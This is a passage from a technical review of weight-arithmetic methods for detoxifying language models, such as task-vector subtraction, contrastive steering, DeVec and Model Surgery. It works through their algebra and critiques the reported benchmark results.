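Subtraction worked well at λ = 1.0, bringing the reproduction rates close to those of GPT-2 models of similar size, which were never trained on the Pile and reproduced 0.4% and 1.9% of the passages. Adding the filter gave no clear benefit over plain subtraction. In the small model, it left the reproduction rate unchanged and made perplexity very slightly worse. In the large model, it lowered perplexity by up to 0.03 points but left a little more memorized text.

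Gao and colleagues attribute this to the missing reference delta. The filtered delta removed nearly as much memorized text as the whole delta did, which is also hard to reconcile with the idea that familiar material produces small coefficients. GPT-Neo had already seen every passage and memorized many of them, so training on them again should have changed little, and the filter should have discarded much of that change. But the threshold is relative to the largest entry, so even small changes can pass it if all the changes are small.

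### Overlap instead of size

Another way to use singular directions is to define the shared part by its overlap with a related task. Lizzo and Heck (2024), in *UNLEARN Efficient Removal of Knowledge in Large Language Models*, first find a matrix T for the task to be removed, training one layer at a time. They then compare its singular vectors with those of related tasks and take out the overlap, which leaves a matrix T′ orthogonal to the related tasks. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) gives the final edit as

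W_new = W − αT′ − (1 − α)T,

where α runs from 0, which subtracts the whole matrix, to 1, which subtracts only the part without overlap. A large change that both tasks need would stay in the model under this rule, whereas Ethos would subtract it for being large.

Lizzo and Heck tested the method on question answering. Removing NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, cut the model's score on it from 0.778 to 0.135, while its score on the similar NaturalQuestions fell only from 0.680 to 0.628. Three competing methods cut the NarrativeQA score to between 0.094 and 0.183, but Lizzo and Heck found that these methods could not separate one task from a similar one. Toxic and non-toxic comments would be harder to separate, because they share almost everything except tone. But the rule would at least protect comment style if the related task were ordinary commenting, and Ethos already trains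 the delta needed for that comparison.

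## Subtracting matched or opposite fine-tunes so that shared skills cancel

The unfiltered variant of Ethos kept nearly all the benefit of the full method just by adding a fine-tune on non-toxic comments and subtracting one on toxic comments. The algebra behind this is short. Suppose the toxic delta is the sum of a shared part s (grammar, comment style, common topics) and a toxic part t. Suppose also that a reference delta, from fine-tuning on non-toxic comments, is the sum of the same s and a part n found only in non-toxic comments. Then

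(s + t) − (s + n) = t − n.

The shared part drops out with no projection, SVD or threshold, and nobody needs to know which weights hold it. The edited model is

θ_new = θ_pre − λ(t − n) = θ_pre − λt + λn.

Because of the last term, the edit also adds whatever distinguishes the reference text. This helps if the non-toxic comments are more polite, but they may also differ in subject. Comments that mention homosexuality are toxic more often than average, so a random set of non-toxic comments contains fewer of them than a toxic set of the same size. The difference t − n would then include that subject as well as the insults, and subtracting it could make the model less able to discuss gay people. A reference set that covers the same subjects as the toxic set, in the same proportions, would avoid this.

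### Conditions for cancellation

For the shared-skill component s to cancel, both deltas must contain it in the same direction and at the same size. Both fine-tunes therefore have to start from the same weights, use similar amounts of text in the same format, and have similar training lengths.

Suppose three numbers measure a delta's shared skill, toxicity and politeness. The toxic delta is (10, 4, 0), and each number in the reference delta grows in proportion to the reference model's training.

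| Training of the reference | Reference delta | Toxic delta minus reference delta |
|---|---|---|
| Same length | (10, 0, 3) | (0, 4, −3) |
| Half as long | (5, 0, 1.5) | (5, 4, −1.5) |
| One and a half times as long | (15, 0, 4.5) | (−5, 4, −4.5) |

If the reference gets only half the training, half of the shared skill stays in the difference, so subtracting at λ = 1 removes 5 units of skill along with 4 units of toxicity. A reference that trains too long makes the edit add 5 units of skill instead, which is probably safer for fluency but makes the model write more like a commenter.

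Doubling the undertrained reference delta would fix the second row, but only because everything in this example grows at the same rate. If skills grow at different rates, no single multiplier cancels them all. Suppose the toxic delta holds 10 units of format and 10 of topic knowledge, while the delta from a shorter reference run holds 9 of format and only 4 of topic knowledge. Multiplying the reference delta by 10/9 cancels the format but leaves 5.6 units of topic knowledge. Multiplying it by 2.5 cancels the topic knowledge but subtracts 12.5 units too much format.

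Different random starting values can also make two LoRA modules a poor match, as with Ext-Sub, because the modules may store the same skill in nearly orthogonal weights. Subtracting one from the other then cancels little in the weights, although the modules' effects on the model's output may still largely cancel.

An experiment by Zhang and colleagues gives some evidence for this. They wanted to classify restaurant reviews as positive or negative using labels only for product reviews. They trained one module to classify product reviews and two more to predict review text, one for restaurants and one for products. They combined the classifier with the difference between the two text modules, in which the general skill of writing reviews should cancel. With LoRA on a small model, accuracy rose from 94.8% to 95.8% on restaurant reviews, and from 91.0% to 91.9% in the reverse direction, from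 restaurants to products. A larger model gained 0.3 points in one direction and nothing in the other. Starting the modules from different random values changed the results only slightly.

Their Alpaca-LoRA experiment avoided the matching problem by subtracting only the change from further toxic training. This needs no reference delta, but the change still includes anything else the starting model had to learn from the toxic data, such as the style of web comments.

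### Contrastive weight steering

*Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* (2025) replaces the neutral reference with a model fine-tuned on the opposite behaviour. The method, contrastive weight steering, has four steps.

1. Write two system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation), one asking for a trait such as sycophancy and the other for its opposite.
2. Have the model answer simple questions under each prompt.
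3. Remove the system prompts and fine-tune one copy of the model on each set of answers, using LoRA. Call the copies θ⁺ and θ⁻.
4. Take the difference w = θ⁺ − θ⁻.

Adding w strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. The same model writes both sets of answers, so they should be much more alike in style and format than comments from different people. The two copies may have received different amounts of training, because the researchers chose the amount that gave the lowest error on held-out data. If the two deltas are s + p and s − p, their difference w is 2p, so a strength of 0.5 on w removes as much of the trait as a strength of 1 on a single delta.

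The researchers tested sycophancy, "evil" and the refusal of harmful requests, but not toxicity. They compared weight steering with activation steering, which leaves the weights unchanged and adds a vector to the model's internal activations as it runs. On sycophancy questions unlike the training examples, activation steering was surprisingly weak. Weight steering did better, especially at changing the content of an answer as well as its tone. On multiple-choice questions about ethical behaviour, activation steering toward evil also generalized less well than weight steering. When the model reasoned before answering, activation steering produced more mismatches between the reasoning and the final choice.

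For the refusal test, the researchers trained a model never to refuse school mathematics problems, then asked it harmful questions worded like those problems. For steering, they had only a narrow set of refusals to flagrantly harmful questions. Weight steering with these examples restored refusals, but activation steering with the same examples did not. Mixing the examples into the mathematics training also generalized surprisingly far. The researchers checked side effects only with narrow multiple-choice tests.

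*Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (Perin, Boscaini and colleagues, 2026) provides a broader outside comparison that includes single deltas. The table shows the paper's attempts to suppress three traits in Llama 3.1 8B. Trait scores run from 0 to 100, and lower is better. The mathematics columns give accuracy on GSM8K, where the unedited model scored 77.1%.

| Trait | Unedited | Activation steering | Single delta | Contrastive | Mathematics, single delta | Mathematics, contrastive |
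|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 95.4 | 58.7 | 8.6 | 1.6 | 75.9% | 77.2% |
| Hallucination | 97.5 | 79.1 | 26.0 | 3.3 | 75.6% | 0.3% |
| Sycophancy | 92.1 | 53.7 | 32.3 | 24.9 | 76.7% | 77.6% |

The contrastive delta suppressed every trait more than the single delta did. For evil and sycophancy, it also preserved mathematics performance slightly better, as the cancellation argument predicts. The difference was larger when adding the evil trait instead of removing it. The single delta cut mathematics performance to 60.0%, and the contrastive delta cut it only to 74.5%.

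Cancelling the shared part did not prevent the hallucination edit from destroying the model's ability to do mathematics. The added term, n, may be the cause. If the opposite of inventing facts is saying that one doesn't know, strengthening that opposite could stop the model from committing to an answer. The edit may instead have been too strong. Perin and colleagues also report that their own method, which builds the weight change from internal signals and needs no fine-tuning, suppresses all three traits better.

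### One-sided and two-sided refusal training

Refusal is closer to detoxification than these traits are, because a model that refuses to write insults produces less toxic text. Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-ΔΘ*, fine-tuned one copy of a model on harmful requests with refusals and another on the same requests with compliant answers. Subtracting the second copy's weights from the first's and adding the result to the original model should make it refuse more. They also tested a one-sided version, which is the copy trained to refuse.

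The one-sided version of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, refused between 19% and 91% of harmless requests, depending on the category of harm it was trained on. Kasliwal and colleagues attribute this failure partly to the lack of a balancing compliance signal in one-sided training. The two-sided edit at a strength of 1.5 refused between 1% and 40% of harmless requests, but it also refused fewer harmful requests than the one-sided model in every category. The next table instead uses the tested strength at which the two-sided edit came closest to the one-sided model's refusal rate for harmful requests.

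| Category | One-sided: harmful refused | One-sided: harmless refused | Two-sided strength | Two-sided: harmful refused | Two-sided: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 99.8% | 57.0% | 2.0 | 99.2% | 42.0% |
| Hate | 99.6% | 18.6% | 2.5 | 98.6% | 23.8% |
| Health | 99.4% | 83.4% | 2.0 | 99.0% | 89.2% |
| Legal | 99.2% | 90.8% | 2.5 | 99.4% | 95.6% |
| Sexual | 99.6% | 68.6% | 2.0 | 100.0% | 82.0% |

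Most of the two-sided edit's apparent advantage disappears. It looks better for crime and worse for hate, health and legal requests. The result for the sexual category is unclear, since at a strength of 1.5 the two-sided edit refused 99.0% of harmful requests and only 32.2% of harmless ones. The two-sided edit's advantage may therefore come from its adjustable strength, which a one-sided delta could have too. Scaling down the one-sided delta would test this, but the comparison includes it only at full strength.

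Cancellation could not help much here because both copies trained only on harmful requests, so neither had to learn to tell them from harmless ones. The difference between the copies can encode "refuse instead of complying", but not which requests to refuse, because neither copy learned that.

### Using opposites to estimate the shared part

If the difference between two opposite deltas isolates the behaviour, their average should isolate everything else:

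½[(s + p) + (s − p)] = s.

Agarwal and Choudhury (2026), in *Geometry of Values*, use the average in this way. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on moral dilemmas with two options, A and B. The right answer always put honesty above justice in one set, justice above autonomy in another, and autonomy above honesty in a third. Before fine-tuning, the models mostly picked whichever option came first.

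They then tried to reverse a preference without training on the reversed answers, by subtracting the whole honesty-over-justice delta from the original model. The resulting model produced garbage. The delta contained both the preference and the ability to answer in the required format, so subtracting it damaged both. This is probably the clearest published example of the problem that all these methods address, although the damaged skill was instruction-following rather than grammar.

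Their solution takes two models with opposite preferences about a different pair of values, for example justice over autonomy and autonomy over justice. The average of the two deltas estimates the instruction part, I. They project the honesty-over-justice delta onto I and take the projection away, which leaves a preference part P. The new model is

θ_new = θ_pre + γI − λP,

so it gains the instruction skill and loses the preference. A search over a separate set of dilemmas chose both strengths, and the best values were usually between 0.3 and 0.8.

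With the 3-billion-parameter model, the reversed preferences kept at least 97% of the accuracy of direct fine-tuning in every language and task except honesty and justice in Hindi, where they kept 85%. The smaller model kept at least 93% on one pair of values and at least 80% on the other two pairs. These percentages make weak results look better than they are, because guessing between two options is right half the time. If direct fine-tuning scores 98%, keeping 80% of that accuracy means scoring about 78%, and guessing would keep 51%.

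Ext-Sub also adds two opposing deltas, but one of them is the toxic delta it splits, so it treats a toxic row as half shared even when that row is unrelated to the other delta. Agarwal and Choudhury build I from other fine-tunes, so a delta with nothing in common with those fine-tunes would have no shared part.

Applying this to toxicity would be harder. The opposing dilemma models are trained on the same stories and differ only in which letter is correct, so their preferences may be close to opposites, but toxic and non-toxic comments are not. The average of the toxic fine-tune, s + t, and the non-toxic one, s + n, is s + (t + n)/2, which contains half of the toxic part t unless n is its exact opposite. Projecting onto that average would treat some toxicity as general skill and leave it in the model.

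Agarwal and Choudhury also tried to build a preference for value A over value C by combining the preferences for A over B and B over C, but accuracy stayed near chance. The angles between the preference deltas were above 80 degrees, so the deltas had almost nothing in common.

### Subtracting and repairing in rounds

In *Reveal and Release*, Xie and colleagues alternate between subtracting a forget module and adding a retain module, and they train each new module on the model that the previous step produced. After T rounds the weights are

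θ_T = θ_pre − λ₀F₀ + (a₁R₁ − λ₁F₁) + … + (a_T R_T − λ_T F_T),

where the F's are forget modules, the R's are retain modules, and a and λ are their strengths. The deltas start from different weights, so they are not matched in the sense of the cancellation argument. The retain module repairs damage after it has happened.

For toxicity, they ran one round after the first subtraction. The scores below are for the challenging openings from RealToxicityPrompts.

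| Stage, Llama 3 8B | Toxicity score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.731 | 7.21 |
| Subtract 3 × first forget module | 0.342 | 7.81 |
| Add 0.3 × retain module | 0.469 | 6.87 |
| Subtract 0.2 × second forget module | 0.305 | 7.55 |

The final model was less toxic than the ones made by Ext-Sub and plain subtraction (both about 0.45), and it had lower perplexity. On the easier openings, Ext-Sub's model was slightly less toxic, at 0.174 compared with 0.184. The table suggests that the round of repair contributed little, since the first subtraction alone had already beaten both alternatives, and the next two steps lowered perplexity by only 0.26 points and the toxicity score by 0.037.

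The training text mattered more. Xie and colleagues searched for instructions that made the model produce varied toxic replies, then trained the forget modules on those replies instead of on toxic text written by people. With strengths matched to give similar toxicity, perplexity was 10.40 after subtracting a module trained on the original RealToxicityPrompts text and 7.81 after subtracting one trained on the model's own replies to the same openings. With the model's own replies to openings from Civil Comments, it was 9.62. They attribute the benefit to a closer match with the model's training distribution. A model has little style or grammar to learn from text it would have written anyway, so the s term may be small from the start and need no cancelling.

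On Mistral 7B, plain subtraction lowered the toxicity score from 0.846 to 0.344 but raised perplexity from 5.0 to 132. The method of Xie and colleagues lowered toxicity to 0.419 and raised perplexity only to 5.7. Ext-Sub left perplexity unchanged but lowered toxicity only to 0.735.

More rounds helped when the goal was to forget how to recognize people's names. The first subtraction lowered the score for people from 0.54 to 0.25, but it also cut the score for organizations from 0.45 to 0.26. Three rounds later, the score for people was 0.14 and the score for organizations had risen to 0.52, above its original level.

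Xie and colleagues argue that their forget and retain modules hardly overlap, so no separation is needed. They compared the eight strongest output directions of each module and got average similarities below 0.05 on what they describe as a scale from 0 to 1. But under their formula, identical sets of eight directions would score only 0.35. Their average score for toxicity, 0.048, means that the two sets share about 2% of their squared length, while random sets in 4,096 dimensions would share about 0.2%. The overlap is small but probably not accidental, and small overlaps can matter when the strength is 3.

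They also tried training a retain module with a penalty for overlapping with the forget module, again on the names task. Adding the ordinary retain module raised the score for people from 0.05 to 0.21, which undid part of the forgetting. With the penalty, it rose to 0.24 instead, and the scores for the other categories were slightly lower than without it, so keeping the modules at right angles did not separate their effects.

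### Cleaner deltas: NegMerge and OrthoReg

Two other methods are meant to improve the delta itself before subtraction. The evidence for both comes from image models, mainly versions of CLIP, which matches pictures with descriptions.

*NegMerge* (Kim, Han and Choe, 2025) fine-tunes a model 10 to 30 times on the same data to be forgotten, varying settings such as the learning rate or the way training images are distorted. For each weight, it averages the changes if they have the same sign in every run, and otherwise sets the change to zero. If three runs change two weights by (0.03, 0.01), (0.05, −0.02) and (0.04, 0.02), the result is (0.04, 0), because the changes to the second weight differ in sign. With 30 runs, only 5% to 10% of the weights change.

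Averaged over eight image-recognition tasks, the accuracy of the smallest CLIP model tested was 48.1% before editing, 23.6% after subtracting the best single delta and 20.8% after NegMerge, with a limit on how much accuracy the model could lose on general images. A reversed version, which kept only the weights with conflicting signs, removed less knowledge. It lowered accuracy on pictures of cars from 59.6% to 40.2%, while the normal version lowered it to 27.4%. This supports keeping only the weights whose signs agree, but the conflicting weights also held a good deal of knowledge about cars.

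Kim and colleagues expect the method to extend to language models but did not test any. Even if it does, agreement between runs would not separate toxicity from grammar. Every run on toxic comments trains the model on the same insults, sentence structure and comment style, so all of these can produce changes with consistent signs. The rule filters out changes that depend on particular training settings but keeps everything the model reliably learns from the data. A reference delta would still be needed to identify the shared language skills.

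*OrthoReg*, from Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, changes the fine-tuning. It adds a penalty to the training error for each matrix:

β‖ΔWᵀΔW − I‖²,

where I is here the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is zero when the columns of ΔW are all at right angles to each other and have length 1. Liu, Yin and colleagues argue that this also pushes the deltas of different tasks toward right angles, so that subtracting one disturbs the others less.

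In their forgetting tests on the smallest CLIP model, the penalty lowered average accuracy after subtraction from 25.1% to 18.6% on the targeted tasks, while accuracy on general images stayed at about 64%. For the largest model, with only the attention layers fine-tuned, it lowered accuracy on the targeted tasks from 24.9% to 14.7%, but also lowered accuracy on general images by one point. The penalty had almost no benefit for some versions of a method that needs more compute and already keeps deltas apart.

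A LoRA module cannot reduce the penalty to zero. A rank-16 delta with 4,096 columns can have at most 16 columns at right angles to each other, so the penalty for each matrix can't fall below 4,080β. The penalty still improved forgetting with LoRA in the image tests, though it lowered the largest model's score on general images by 1.4 points.

OrthoReg may also hinder cancellation. Subtracting matched fine-tunes removes the shared skills s only if both deltas store them in the same direction, but OrthoReg tends to make the deltas more orthogonal to each other. In the extreme case, the toxic and non-toxic deltas would store the same grammar in orthogonal weights, and their difference would contain both copies, one with a minus sign. The penalty therefore seems better suited to subtracting a single fine-tune than to subtracting the difference of two.

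## DeVec: removing what the toxic delta shares with a pool of unrelated fine-tunes

Cancelling shared skills by subtraction requires a second fine-tune that closely matches the toxic one. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2025) instead uses fine-tunes that other people have already published. Hugging Face hosts versions of Llama 2 for dialogue, medicine, physics and many other uses, and each has a delta. The paper's method, DeVec, looks for output directions that the toxic delta shares with these other deltas. It treats the shared directions as general skill and subtracts the rest of the toxic delta from the model.

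On Llama 2 7B, the edit cut toxic output by more than half on one benchmark and by almost 90% on another, with small losses on control tasks. The split's contribution to this reduction is unclear because the plain-subtraction baseline used a different toxic delta.

### The procedure

With one other delta, DeVec takes six steps for each weight matrix. Let W₁ be the toxic delta and W₂ the other.

1. Take the SVD of each delta and collect its output directions u as the columns of a matrix U.
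2. Build the projector P = UUᵀ. Multiplying a vector by P projects it onto the delta's column space, the set of all outputs the delta can produce.
3. Multiply the two projectors to get P₁P₂.
4. Find the eigenvectors of this product, the vectors z that it only rescales: P₁P₂z = μz. The factor μ is the eigenvalue. Keep the eigenvectors whose eigenvalue exceeds 0.85.
5. Put these eigenvectors side by side in a matrix Z. The shared component is ZZᵀW₁.
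6. Subtract what is left: W_new = W − λ(W₁ − ZZᵀW₁).

If a direction lies in both column spaces, neither projection changes it, so its eigenvalue is 1. If it lies in the toxic delta's space at a right angle to the other space, the second projector reduces it to zero. Eigenvalues between 0 and 1 are the squared cosines of the principal angles between the two spaces. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one space and any direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest among directions at right angles to those already used. *Comparing the Methods of Alternating and Simultaneous Projections for Two Subspaces* (2023) gives the general result for the symmetric product P₁P₂P₁, which has the same nonzero eigenvalues as P₁P₂.

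Suppose a layer has three outputs and the toxic delta has rows (3, 1), (1, 2) and (0, 0), so it can change only the first two outputs. The other delta can change the output along (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.8, 0.6). The direction (1, 0, 0) lies in both spaces and has eigenvalue 1. The toxic direction (0, 1, 0) becomes (0, 0.64, 0.48) when projected onto the other space and (0, 0.64, 0) when projected back, so its eigenvalue is 0.64, the square of the cosine 0.8. Because 0.64 is below the 0.85 threshold, DeVec doesn't treat this direction as shared, and it subtracts only the second row of the toxic delta.

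If the other delta's second direction were (0, 0.96, 0.28), the eigenvalue would be 0.92, so DeVec would class the whole toxic delta as shared and subtract nothing. The cut-off of 0.85 corresponds to an angle of about 23 degrees, and DeVec never classes a direction as partly shared.

The projector discards the singular values, so DeVec ignores how far either fine-tune moved along a direction, which Ethos relies on. It also ignores the input directions. If a physics fine-tune raised an output in response to equations and a toxic one raised the same output in response to mentions of a minority group, DeVec would count that output direction as shared, although the two models learned different things.

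For a toxic LoRA module, the toxicity-specific component is (I − ZZᵀ)BA, where I is the identity matrix. Only B changes and the rank cannot rise, so the edit is easy to store.

### The problem of full-rank deltas

DeVec can separate two deltas only if each leaves some output directions unchanged. If W₂ has 4,096 outputs and can change all of them independently, its projector P₂ is the identity, so P₁P₂ equals P₁. Every toxic direction then has eigenvalue 1, meaning it is fully shared, and removing the shared directions leaves nothing to subtract from the model.

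The formula with which Damirchi and colleagues define the projector has this difficulty built in:

P = W(WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀ.

For a square delta, the inverse exists only if W has full rank, and then P is the identity. The simpler form UUᵀ also works for lower ranks, but only after removing the directions with zero singular values. This step is necessary because standard SVD software returns 4,096 output directions for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, whatever its rank.

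The toxic deltas came from DoRA, a variant of LoRA, at rank 256. As *MAP* (2025) explains, DoRA adds a low-rank update to the original matrix, normalizes each column of the sum and rescales it by a learned number. If the diagonal matrix D holds the net factor for each column, the finished matrix is (W + BA)D, and the delta is

(W + BA)D − W = BAD + W(D − I).

The first term has a rank of at most 256. The second term contains the original weights and can have full rank when the factors differ from 1. Training at rank 256 therefore does not limit the delta to rank 256, unless the researchers kept only BA.

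The downloaded models are a harder case because some had far more training. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) examined Llama 2 7B after full fine-tuning on up to 20 billion tokens of code. In one attention matrix, it took about 2,000 of the 4,096 directions to account for 90% of the delta's variance. Even after 0.25 billion tokens, the deltas needed ranks 10 to 100 times larger than typical LoRA ranks. The paper analyzed only continued pre-training, and fine-tuning on instructions might produce lower ranks. But one model in DeVec's pool, EMMA-500, also went through continued pre-training, on 74 billion tokens in 500 languages.

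Neither the main text nor the appendices of the DeVec paper give a rank cut-off. The choice would matter a great deal, since large subspaces overlap by chance. *Spectral Discovery of Jointly Smooth Features for Multimodal Data* (2020) gives an approximation for the largest squared cosine between two random subspaces of dimension d in N dimensions:

4s(1 − s), where s = (d − ½)/(N − 1).

With 4,096 outputs and 256 directions per delta, the largest eigenvalue expected by chance is 0.23, so an eigenvalue above 0.85 would be strong evidence of real overlap. The chance value rises to 0.85 at about 1,250 directions per delta and exceeds 0.99 at 2,000. At ranks that high, DeVec would find shared directions even between unrelated deltas.

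DeVec could have produced an edit even without a cut-off. In Llama 2 7B, each layer has two matrices, called gate and up, with 4,096 inputs and 11,008 outputs. A delta for one of these can span at most 4,096 dimensions of the 11,008-dimensional output space, so its projector is never the identity. In the other matrices, full-rank deltas would make everything shared. DeVec would then edit only the gate and up matrices and leave the attention matrices unchanged, which differs from the method the paper describes. Releasing the number of directions kept in each matrix would make clear whether a cut-off was used.

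### Three or more deltas

Step 5 is sound when there are two projectors. Although P₁P₂ is usually not symmetric, its eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues are also eigenvectors of P₁P₂P₁, which is symmetric. They can be chosen at right angles to each other, so ZZᵀ is a true projector. *The numerical range and the spectrum of a product* (2012) shows that the eigenvalues of P₁P₂ lie between 0 and 1.

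For a larger pool, Damirchi and colleagues propose multiplying all the projectors together, P₁P₂…P_k, but these guarantees do not hold for that product. For example, three lines in a plane at angles of 0, 60 and 120 degrees give an eigenvalue of 0.5 × 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.125, which is negative and so cannot be the square of a cosine. Changing the order of multiplication can change the eigenvectors when there are three projectors, and the eigenvalues too when there are four or more.

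The split goes wrong when the eigenvectors are not at right angles. Suppose Z holds (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). ZZᵀ turns a toxic delta of (1, 0) into (1.36, 0.48), so the "shared component" is longer than the delta it came from. The remainder is (−0.36, −0.48), and subtracting it moves the model further in the toxic direction. The paper writes the eigendecomposition as ZΛZᵀ, where Λ holds the eigenvalues, but this form requires a symmetric matrix. One remedy would be to average the projectors instead of multiplying them, because the average is symmetric and does not depend on their order.

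The appendices do not address these problems. Two of them report tests on pairs of artificial matrices, with no third delta. In the first test, the matrices had 100 known shared directions. DeVec recovered all of them when there was no noise and stayed within 30 degrees of them on average with moderate noise, though a direction 30 degrees off would have an eigenvalue of 0.75 and fail the method's own threshold. The second test compares DeVec with a standard algorithm for principal angles and finds that the two methods' shared subspaces lie less than 6 degrees apart.

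Chaining also changes the meaning of "shared". *Geometric, spectral and asymptotic properties of averaged products of projections* (Badea and Lyubich, 2010) recounts a theorem by von Neumann and Halperin that repeatedly applying the whole chain of projections converges to the projection onto the intersection of all the subspaces. Only directions that every delta contains have an eigenvalue of exactly 1, so adding a model can shrink the exactly shared part but never enlarge it. A fixed threshold also becomes stricter as the chain grows. If eight deltas each have one direction, and any two of these directions have a cosine of 0.96, every pair passes the test with an eigenvalue of 0.96² = 0.92, but the chain of eight fails with an eigenvalue of 0.96⁸ = 0.72.

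A larger chained pool should therefore protect less of the toxic delta, but Damirchi and colleagues report that larger pools protected the control tasks better. The most likely explanation is that they did not use one long chain for toxicity. They describe applying the method "iteratively" to the pool, which may mean comparing the toxic delta with one model at a time and removing the overlap before moving on to the next. "Shared" would then mean shared with any model in the pool, and each comparison would need only two projectors.

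### Toxicity on Llama 2 7B

Damirchi and colleagues trained two toxic deltas, one on RealToxicityPrompts and the other on ToxiGen, a set of about 250,000 machine-generated toxic and non-toxic statements. They kept only the toxic examples and trained the model to predict each example's continuation but not its prompt. Training took 7 passes through RealToxicityPrompts and 15 through ToxiGen.

They then removed what each toxic delta shared with the pool, subtracted the remainder from Llama 2 7B, and tested the resulting model for toxicity and on four control tasks. Three of these tasks (GSM8K, Big-Bench-Hard and MMLU) also appear in the Ext-Sub experiments, and the fourth, TydiQA, tests question answering in a range of languages. The figures below are percentages or scores out of 100.

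| Method | ToxiGen toxicity | RealToxicityPrompts toxicity | Average of control tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.1 | 51.4 | 35.9 |
| Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments | 86.7 | 34.4 | 22.9 |
| Plain subtraction | 73.1 | 17.3 | 31.5 |
| Contrastive decoding | 73.5 | 14.6 | 35.6 |
| Safe activation | 71.9 | 38.9 | 34.2 |
| Feature subtraction | 53.5 | 15.9 | 21.6 |
| Model Surgery | 39.9 | 5.17 | 34.9 |
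| DeVec | 32.1 | 5.90 | 34.2 or 34.7 |

DeVec has two control averages because the table reports each control task once per toxic delta. The first is apparently for the ToxiGen delta and the second for the RealToxicityPrompts delta. The abstract's "47% toxicity reduction" is a drop of 47 percentage points on ToxiGen, which is a relative reduction of 59%.

Every row except DeVec's comes from an earlier paper, *Model Surgery* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024). This includes the row for plain subtraction, so the figures 73.1 and 32.1 come from different toxic deltas. *Model Surgery* trained its delta on the Jigsaw data set of online comments, while DeVec's deltas came from the data sets that also supplied the tests.

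The difference in training text could explain much of the gap, especially on ToxiGen, which has many statements that are hateful toward demographic groups but contain no slurs or swear words. A delta from abusive comments may barely cover such statements, while one from 15 passes through ToxiGen's own toxic statements surely would. Damirchi and colleagues attribute the weak result for plain subtraction to the shared component, but they do not report what happens when they subtract their own toxic deltas whole, which is the most important missing control.

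Combining two edited models in one row also makes DeVec look better, since the Model Surgery row describes only one model. If each delta was scored only on its own data set, as the table implies, no single DeVec model has been shown to reach both 32.1 and 5.90. Scoring the ToxiGen edit on RealToxicityPrompts, and the RealToxicityPrompts edit on ToxiGen, would show whether either edit removes toxicity in general or just one type of toxic text.

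On control tasks, plain subtraction lost 4.4 points on average, mostly on Big-Bench-Hard, where the score fell from 39.0 to 30.1. DeVec scored 37.8 and 36.3 there with its two deltas. It also kept its mathematics score, but lost about two points on MMLU with either delta. These results rule out a general collapse in the model's abilities but are weaker evidence about fluency. The earlier paper reports perplexity on Wikipedia text for every method, including 6.10 for the original model, 7.69 after plain subtraction and 6.53 after Model Surgery. The DeVec paper leaves out the perplexity column and does not measure repetition.

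### Model Surgery

The strongest competing method in the table does not use a toxic fine-tune. Wang, Yue and colleagues run labelled comments through Llama 2, average the model's internal signals over each comment, and train a linear classifier on these averages to tell toxic comments from non-toxic ones. The classifier is right about 90% of the time on new comments. Its weights give a "probe", a direction in the model's internal signals that is associated with toxicity.

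Next, they edit the gate matrices, whose rows act as switches. Each row lets its part of the layer contribute when the incoming signal points the same way as the row. From 352,256 rows, they pick the 16,384 that point most strongly away from the probe. These rows usually stay off when the text is toxic. They add 1.08 times the probe to each row, so toxic input now turns these rows on and pushes the output away from the toxic direction. The whole procedure took half an hour on one graphics processor, compared with 6.9 hours for plain subtraction.

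Model Surgery did better than DeVec on RealToxicityPrompts (5.17 against 5.90) and had a slightly higher average on the control tasks than either DeVec edit, but these differences are under a point and could easily be due to chance. Model Surgery left the MMLU score unchanged at 41.7, and DeVec's RealToxicityPrompts edit did better on TydiQA. DeVec did better on ToxiGen by 7.8 points, but it had the advantage of training on ToxiGen, while Model Surgery's probe was trained on Jigsaw comments.

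The original table also includes direct preference optimization (DPO), which the DeVec paper leaves out. DPO trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. It lowered toxicity to 68.7 on ToxiGen and 8.5 on RealToxicityPrompts, with a control average of 35.6. Its RealToxicityPrompts score was within three points of DeVec's, and the model lost less general ability.

Wang, Yue and colleagues also ran controls that would be useful for DeVec. When they replaced the probe with random noise but edited the same rows, toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts fell only to 41.2. When they added the real probe to random rows, it fell to 15.0, so both the probe and the choice of rows mattered. The equivalent control for DeVec would be to remove random output directions from the toxic delta, as many as the pool identified, and subtract the rest from the model. If that worked as well as DeVec, the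 pool would be helping only by making the delta smaller.

Their explanation of why general skill survives relies on measurements of the running model. The probe is almost orthogonal to the signals that mathematics problems and other control prompts produce, so adding it to some rows hardly affects those prompts. DeVec uses only the weights, so it cannot show whether a toxicity-specific direction matters for ordinary text.

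Some of the detoxified text is harmless but meaningless. After a list of hateful statements about transgender people, the original Llama 2 added another, while the model edited by Model Surgery wrote that they "are a part of the very thing they are a part of". The Model Surgery paper includes several similar examples. The DeVec paper has no sample text from its language models.

### Does the shared component hold general skill?

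The best evidence for DeVec's premise comes from image recognition. Damirchi and colleagues left out each of ten data sets in turn and tried to improve CLIP's accuracy on the omitted data set using only deltas from the other nine. They adjusted the strength of each delta using training images from the omitted data set.

| What they added to CLIP | Average accuracy on the left-out data set |
|---|---|
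| Nothing | 46.7% |
| Whole deltas | 58.3% |
| Unique components only | 55.3% |
| Shared components only | 61.5% |

Shared components helped most on data the deltas had never seen, as we would expect of general skills. But the unique components also raised accuracy, by 8.6 points. If a toxic delta behaves the same way, its toxicity-specific component also contains useful skills, which DeVec would subtract along with the toxicity.

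The advantage of the shared components may also come partly from having more strengths to adjust. Each pair of deltas has one shared component, and nine deltas form 36 pairs, so this version probably had about four times as many strengths to adjust as the others.

A similar test would be easy to run on language. Adding the shared component of the toxic delta to Llama 2 should improve its handling of ordinary text without making it more toxic. If toxicity rose, the split would have left some of it in the shared component. The paper doesn't report this experiment.

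### Pool size and threshold

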